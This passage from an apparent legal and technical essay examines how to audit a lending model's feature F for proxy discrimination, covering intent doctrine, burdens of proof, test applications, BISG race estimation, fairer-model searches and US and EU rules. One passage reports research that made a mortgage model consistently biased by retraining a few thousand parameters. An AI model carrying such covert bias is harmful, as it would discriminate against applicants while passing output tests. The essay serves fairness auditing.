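| Disparate impact | Approval rates, justification and alternatives | No | The rates don't depend on the label |
| Swisher's proposed ceiling | Decisions and group membership | No | The score is 35% under every label |
| California's definition of a proxy | How closely F correlates with group B | No | The correlation doesn't depend on the label |
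| But-for test | Decisions with and without the signal | No | The same 160 refusals become approvals |
| Discriminatory purpose (*Feeney*) | What people at the lender wanted | Only through their beliefs | Someone could choose F to exclude group B even if F represented income |
| 2026 federal credit rule | That F functions as a proxy and someone intended it to | Possibly | The rule doesn't define "function as proxies" |
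| British test of exact correspondence | Whom the criterion disadvantages | Not directly | The result depends on how the auditor splits F |
| *CHEZ* | Whether ethnic origin determined the treatment | Possibly, for the 80 people outside group B | Their claim depends on F counting as group B |

The label matters more once the lender deletes the signal. The but-for test then has no signal to vary, unless a court treats an address or an income as part of race. An American borrower who can't use disparate impact can rely only on the tests of purpose and of whether something functions as a proxy.

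### A lender that learns and continues

A test of purpose depends on what people know and want, and an audit can change what they know. Suppose an auditor tells the lender how closely F tracks group B, and the lender keeps using F. Under *Feeney*, the question is whether the lender did so "because of" this link or "in spite of" it.

Fagan argues that continuing to use a trait after learning of such a link makes discriminatory intent more plausible. He imagines a university that routinely rejects applicants with an accent, which substitutes for national origin 95% of the time. The stronger the link, the harder it is to believe that the university hasn't noticed it, especially after someone has pointed it out.

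The case for liability is strongest if the trait serves no other purpose. Suppose a university's algorithm considers which high school each applicant attended, and for a fifth of applicants the school almost perfectly reveals their race. If grades and test scores would achieve the university's goal equally well, the school variable only sorts applicants by race. Fagan concludes that "knowing use of a superfluous proxy amounts to discrimination".

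The U.S. Department of Justice's manual on Title VI notes that discriminatory intent need not be the only motive, so a lender's wish to make money does not rule it out. In European scholarship, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* distinguishes "masking", where a company hides deliberate discrimination behind a proxy such as a postcode, from accidental discrimination by proxy, which usually counts as indirect discrimination. A lender that learns its model discriminates by proxy and keeps using it may have started by accident, but its conduct now looks much like masking from the outside.

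The best argument on the other side comes from *Feeney* itself, which held that knowing nearly all veterans were men did not amount to a discriminatory purpose. F is less closely linked to group B than veteran status was to being male, and the lender can say it would keep F even if the link disappeared, provided F still predicted default.

If an audit report could prove a discriminatory purpose, lenders would be safer not commissioning one. Companies already have reason to keep their tests private. Swisher reports that in May 2026 the judge in Mobley's case denied him Workday's bias-testing data after accepting that the company's lawyers had curated it for legal advice. The judge added that the underlying data might still be available. Law firms now advise employers to run such tests through their lawyers. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate*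 (2026), disparate-impact liability instead gives developers a reason to test and correct their systems.

Dropping F also carries a legal risk. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, in the California Law Review, explains that designers have to take race into account to prevent bias, and that scholars have begun to question whether this is legal. If the lender drops F because of its effect on group B, a rejected applicant from another group could argue that dropping it was also "because of" race. Swisher replies that limiting a system's overall correlation with race doesn't treat any individual differently by race, but admits that a hostile court might disagree.

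Prince and Schwarcz's test could help decide between "because of" and "in spite of". If F predicts default only by picking out members of group B, a lender that knows this and keeps F for the profit is relying on the link to the group, even without ill will toward it.

Rejecting a better alternative can also be evidence of intent. Suppose 15% of low-income applicants default and 5% of other applicants do, regardless of group or district. With F, the lender approves 600 people, of whom 38 default. If it instead refused all low-income applicants, it would still approve 600, but only 30 would default. The approval rate would rise from 20% to 40% for group B and fall from 86.7% to 73.3% for everyone else. If the lender saw these figures and kept F, it would be giving up money while refusing more members of group B, and a court could reasonably infer discriminatory intent.

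In that case, F predicts default only because it tracks income, so a theory that bases content on training would support the label "low income". That label sounds the most innocent, even though the evidence of intent would be strong.

Fagan would generally prefer the law to ignore intentions. He argues that a lawmaker concerned with social welfare should look for less harmful methods, even though foreseeing harm may be less culpable than intending it. If an army plans to bomb a munitions factory and foresees that 100 civilians will die, the lawmaker should look for an alternative, such as a guided missile that would destroy the factory and kill only 50. Similarly, a court could compare F with a rule that refuses people by income, and require the less discriminatory rule if it served the lender equally well. For near-perfect substitutes for a protected attribute, he proposes strict liability,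 which applies whatever the user intended. His approach replaces speculation about motives with a comparison that a statistician can make, but borrowers could no longer demand that comparison under the amended credit rule.

Trial courts have ruled differently on intent at an early stage. Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination by Workday failed in July 2024. But in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the D.C. Superior Court let claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact proceed over an algorithm that decides which Facebook and Instagram users see an advertisement.

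Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, describes the allegations in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. According to the complaint, white users were more likely to see Meta's ads for public schools, while Black users were more likely to see those for for-profit colleges, although the advertisers had chosen neutral criteria. Researchers had documented skewed delivery of other ads for years, and in an earlier settlement Meta had agreed to reduce the skew for housing, employment and credit ads, but not for education ads. A plaintiff could argue that Meta knew of the problem and chose not to fix it for education. The court decided only that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate District of Columbia law, which may be more generous to plaintiffs than federal law.

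### Burdens of proof

Courts often have to decide without knowing what happened, so they give one side the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that her version of the facts is more likely than not to be true, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In EU discrimination cases, the burden moves to the defendant once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. These rules work well for questions like whether a manager chose district D to keep out group B, because that question has a factual answer.

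People disagree more about who should have to find a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that claimants usually have less money, less expertise and less knowledge of the model than the company they challenge. Yet they may have to train a model that performs as well as the company's, while the company keeps its data and methods secret. Swisher would make companies justify any model that exceeds the ceiling.

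Fagan would leave the burden on claimants, because a company has an incentive to stop searching too early, and a court would find it expensive to determine whether the search was reasonable. He proposes a competition in which both sides build algorithms and the court compares them on data that, ideally, neither side has seen. The algorithm that achieves the goal with the least reliance on proxies wins. If an employer hasn't stated its goal, the claimant could suggest one, and a judge who found it reasonable could require the employer to state its own. The competition is a good idea if claimants can get suitable data, a condition Fagan acknowledges. The ruling on Workday's tests shows that claimants may have to do without the company's own results.

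None of these rules helps if no further fact would settle the question. Suppose an applicant had to prove that F was more likely than not about group B. The label "group B" fits 84% of applicants, but that doesn't make it 84% likely to be correct, because "district D" and "low income" fit equally well and three competing labels can't each be 84% likely.

If the court considered the three labels equally likely and ruled out any others, each would have a probability of one third, and the applicant would lose. If the lender instead had to prove that F was more likely than not about group B's district or income, it would win, because those two labels have a combined probability of two thirds. But adding "at least two of the three traits" and "high risk of default" to the list would change the probabilities without anyone having learned anything about F, so the verdict would depend on which labels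 the court counted.

A court would do better to treat the dispute as a question of law about what "proxy" means in the relevant rule. Judges would answer it by interpreting the rule, so neither side would have to prove what F represents. Once they had chosen a meaning, ordinary evidence would be useful again. Old loan records are relevant if a proxy is a feature that predicts default only through group B, while emails and minutes are relevant if it is a feature that someone chose for its link to group B. But to choose between these meanings, the judges may have to say what discrimination is and why the law protects race, the questions that Hellman thinks make the proxy problem hard.

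## Auditing when several readings fit

A lender may need an audit years before any court rules on what "proxy" means. In the meantime, an auditor can find out how the model treats different applicants without deciding what F represents. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate readings before running any test.
2. Build applications on which the readings predict different decisions.
3. Record the feature and the decision for each application.
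4. Repeat the tests in new contexts.
5. Report every reading that survives, and whether the legal verdict differs between them.

The list of possible readings comes first because a test designed around one suspected reading tends to confirm it. For F, the list would include "group B", "district D", "low income", "at least two of the three traits" and "high risk of default".

### Test cases for F

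The auditor can write her own applications, such as one with a group-B name, a high income and an address outside D. She chooses the name, so she doesn't need to know any real applicant's race. The table shows what the lender actually does with six such applications, and what it would do if F followed each reading exactly.

| Application | "Group B" | "District D" | "Low income" | "At least two" | Actual decision |
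|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-B name, high income, outside D | refusal | approval | approval | approval | approval |
| Other name, high income, in D | approval | refusal | approval | approval | approval |
| Other name, low income, outside D | approval | approval | refusal | approval | approval |
| Group-B name, high income, in D | refusal | refusal | approval | refusal | refusal |
| Group-B name, low income, outside D | refusal | approval | refusal | refusal | refusal |
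| Other name, low income, in D | approval | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |

Only "at least two" correctly describes when F fires on all six applications; each single-trait label is wrong about two of them. The single-trait labels could still be correct about what F represents, because someone who favours "group B" can call the two mismatches the model's mistakes. The report should therefore separate claims about when F fires from claims about what it represents.

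The table omits "high risk of default" because that reading's predictions depend on repayment records and may match those of "at least two". If the model had more inputs, the auditor could distinguish the two readings by adding a recent bankruptcy to an application, which would raise the risk of default without changing any of the three traits.

In the lender's files, 320 of the 1,000 applicants have either a low income or an address in D, but not both. The lender refuses all 160 of them in group B and approves the other 160. This comparison uses only inputs and decisions, so it holds whichever reading is correct. The matching comparison for district gives the same result, so the auditor should publish both.

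The result for group B depends on testing borderline applicants. The lender approves everyone with a high income outside D and refuses everyone with a low income in D, whatever their names. An auditor who swapped names only on strong applications would find no discrimination.

The legal verdict on the 160 refusals in group B is the same under every reading. The 80 poor residents of D outside the group might have a claim under European law, but only if F counts as group B, so the auditor should report that their case depends on how F is read.

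### If neighbourhood is not an acceptable ground

The comparison above holds district and income fixed, which treats both as acceptable grounds for a decision. If the auditor, or the regulator she reports to, rules that district is not acceptable, she should compare people with the same income, wherever they live.

The lender refuses all low-income members of group B and half of the other low-income applicants. Among higher-income applicants, it refuses half of group B and nobody else. The gap in refusal rates is 50 percentage points at both income levels.

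The ruling also changes how many refusals count against the lender. The lender refuses 320 members of group B. It would refuse 160 if it treated them like other people with the same district and income, or 120 if it treated them like other people with the same income. The excess rises from 160 refusals to 200, and it would be about 267 if the auditor accepted neither district nor income as a ground for refusal.

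People outside group B are affected too. Nobody can reach two points on income alone, so if neither the signal nor the address may count, all 400 refusals depended on a ground the auditor has rejected. These include the 160 people with all three traits, who had no but-for claim when she varied only the signal. The model is the same under both rulings, so the report should give the figures for each and say who chose between them.

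### Testing in new contexts

The approval gap can change when the lender moves to another city, even if its rule stays the same. If the three traits were equally common there but unrelated to one another, the lender would approve 36% of group B and 84% of everyone else. The gap would be 48 points instead of 66.7, but the crossed applications would produce the same decisions as before.

A language model's decision rule may change with the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that models that looked fair in hiring tests showed bias once the prompt described a real employer, and that combinations of details such as company, location and selectivity could alter the bias unpredictably. An auditor should therefore test with the prompts, documents and acceptance rates that the company uses, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Even then, her findings cover only the contexts she tested.

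### Estimating race

The auditor can choose the names on invented applications, but to calculate real approval rates she needs to know each applicant's race. American mortgage lenders must record it, while lenders offering other kinds of credit generally may not. They often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the area where they live:

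P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area, and the sum runs over all groups. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. The formula assumes that surname and area are independent within each racial group. This is often false because relatives with the same surname may live near one another.

Suppose the lender's files contained no reliable signal of group B and surnames revealed nothing, so each applicant's probability of membership started at the base rate of 40%. An address in D would raise it to 60%, and an address elsewhere would lower it to 26.7%. If the auditor put everyone in the more probable group, she would label every resident of D "group B" and nobody else. Among the 320 applicants with either a low income or an address in D, but not both, the lender would then appear to refuse half of each group. The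 160/160 result would disappear because her race column would record only whether each applicant lived in D.

Keeping the probabilities instead of assigning labels doesn't solve the problem. Group B's estimated share of the people for whom F fires would be 53%, when the true share is 80%. In Sharma's test, F would appear to raise the odds of membership by a factor of 1.7 instead of 6, so it would pass at a cut-off of 3. Sharma recommends lowering the cut-off to allow for this.

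Real surnames are more informative, but the errors are still large. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. BIFSG labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, or 32%, as White. The paper then matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. By self-reported race, premiums were about $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Mixing up the groups would by itself have shrunk this gap to $1.71. The gap by estimated race was instead $3.42, because the errors were related to where people lived and so to the premiums. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too small.

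An auditor can't assume that using estimated race understates or overstates discrimination. She could ask a sample of applicants to report their race and use the answers to measure the errors in the estimates. If that isn't possible, she can report the range of racial gaps consistent with the estimates.

### Searching for a fairer model

A search for a less discriminatory model compares alternatives by performance and disparity, so it doesn't require a label for F. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders run these searches. Most who described a method said their firms removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

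The table shows what a search might find for the lender if the base default rate is 5% and each trait adds 5 percentage points. Every rule approves 600 people.

| Rule | Defaults | Group B approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with at least two traits (current) | 42 (7.0%) | 20% | 86.7% |
| Refuse everyone in D | 46 (7.7%) | 40% | 73.3% |
| Refuse everyone with a low income | 46 (7.7%) | 40% | 73.3% |
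| In group B, refuse those with all three traits; outside it, refuse anyone in D or with a low income | 50 (8.3%) | 60% | 60% |

The second and third rules halve the gap but lead to four more defaults, and neither needs the signal of group B. But the second rule refuses people by neighbourhood, which is redlining. The search rates it exactly as good as refusing people by income, so someone still has to decide whether neighbourhood is an acceptable ground. The search can avoid the dispute about what F represents, but the same dispute can arise over the inputs to whatever replaces F. The last rule closes the gap completely by applying a different standard to each group, which would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

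There is also disagreement about whether four more defaults are acceptable. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports several working standards, such as performance within one or two percentage points of the current model or within the margin of error. Black and colleagues found that the business side of a firm usually decides, and some modelling teams rejected any loss of performance. Two interviewees thought this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance fall by several per cent before retraining it.

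Lenders also restrict the search because they fear that using data on race to build a model could count as disparate treatment. Many don't let their modellers see such data, or even the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because with enough runs they could work out applicants' demographics.

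A fairer model must also stay fairer on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, if no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. The rule could memorise the people in the first and approve everyone in the second. They conclude that courts should ask how a model is likely to perform in future, which can't be determined from existing data alone.

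They also tested an honest search on the Adult data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data and picked the version with the smallest disparity on a second set of data. On a third set, the chosen model had less disparity on average than an arbitrary one and was just as useful. The more versions they trained, the less likely they were to pick the one that was fairest on new data, but a company can improve on its current model without finding the fairest possible one.

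A lender can't justify a gap in approval rates between groups solely by claiming that accuracy makes it mathematically unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's utility as its approval rate for people who would repay minus a multiple of its approval rate for people who would default. With a multiple of 1, the lender's model scores 0.25, because those rates are 62.7% and 38.2%. Their theorem implies that some rule with equal approval rates across groups could score as high as 0.94. However, the proof allows the rule to use each person's actual outcome, which no lender knows, so it doesn't show that a practical alternative exists.

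Finding the best alternative is too hard for any computer in the worst case, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information could efficiently get arbitrarily close to it.

Outsiders have less to work with. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes that a claimant train as few as seven small models and extrapolate from them to estimate the best trade-off a large model could achieve. She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. If the company's model fell far short of the estimated best trade-off, that would be evidence that a fairer model exists. The method is promising, but the experiments used synthetic data, so it is not yet ready to decide a case.

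### When to look inside the model

The lender's model has three inputs and eight possible kinds of applicant, so the auditor can learn its whole rule from its decisions. With access to its internals, she could learn whether it adds up points or applies a racial double standard that produces the same decisions. Either way, the but-for verdict on the 160 refusals would be the same, and so would the obvious repair, which is to stop using the signal. I don't think she should spend much to find out.

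The case for access is stronger with a model that reads free text, because nobody can test every possible application and internal activity can suggest which ones to try. If a direction learned from names also responds to colleges, the auditor can write CVs that vary the college and the applicant's stated income separately. She would then base her findings on the model's decisions rather than on the label she gave the direction.

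Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing outputs alone is insufficient, because their mortgage model approved both groups equally while its internal activity differed between them. They also made the model consistently biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. This is a good reason to repeat an audit after any update, though it's less clear that the internal difference made the model so easy to change.

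Access also has drawbacks. Developers guard their models as trade secrets, the work requires paying specialists, and the tools may find nothing that auditors can interpret, as happened with the mortgage model. Access is worth seeking if a possible result would change the legal verdict, the repair or the next set of test applications, but not if the only aim is to decide whether F means "group B" or "at least two traits".

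### What current rules require

American lenders have tested their models mainly because regulators examine them. Staff told Black and colleagues that they worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Regulators never prescribed a method, and one engineer said firms tested little beyond race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rule, so lenders may now have less reason to test.

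New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias each year before using them (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, 2026). The audit compares outcomes by sex and race. An employer that screened applicants with F would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.23, which is group B's selection rate divided by everyone else's. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require auditors to examine what the tool represents internally. Black and colleagues cite several studies that try to explain the law's limited effect by looking for weaknesses in it.

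Colorado's insurance rules have required less testing than the drafts proposed. A 2021 statute prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data and the models that use it. In 2023, the state proposed that life insurers test their decisions using BIFSG, according to the law firm Troutman (2023). It has adopted governance rules instead, which have covered car and health insurers since October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The state still had not adopted testing rules when the regulator reissued its guidance in June 2026. Until it does, insurers needn't describe such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), Debevoise doubted whether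 the state would require BIFSG at all, given its error rate.

In May 2026, Colorado also replaced its general AI statute, the 2024 AI Act, before it had taken effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower. It applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, insurance and health care. Companies must keep records and tell people when they use automated tools, as 葉 reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the tool's role, and to tell the person how to request a human review. These duties don't include testing for bias.

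The lender could probably satisfy the duty to explain without deciding what F represents. It could tell a woman from group B with a good income that it refused her because of the signal and her address together, and that it would have approved her if either had been different. That explanation would also give her most of the evidence for a discrimination claim. But the statute doesn't let individuals sue under it, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them.

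The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most tools for credit scoring and hiring, must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, and Ceccon and colleagues say the amount of effort required is "left completely undefined". Their experiments suggest that checking whether a dataset includes enough members of each group isn't enough, because biased labels combined with strong proxies did more harm than underrepresentation.

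Article 10(5) of the Act lets these developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission is for developers, so an independent auditor working for a claimant can't assume it covers her.

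The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. It also proposed letting more organisations use sensitive data to detect bias. A company planning an audit needs to check which dates and permissions now apply.

None of these rules requires a company to show what its model's internal features represent. The EU AI Act does let authorities demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that tests and documents are not enough.
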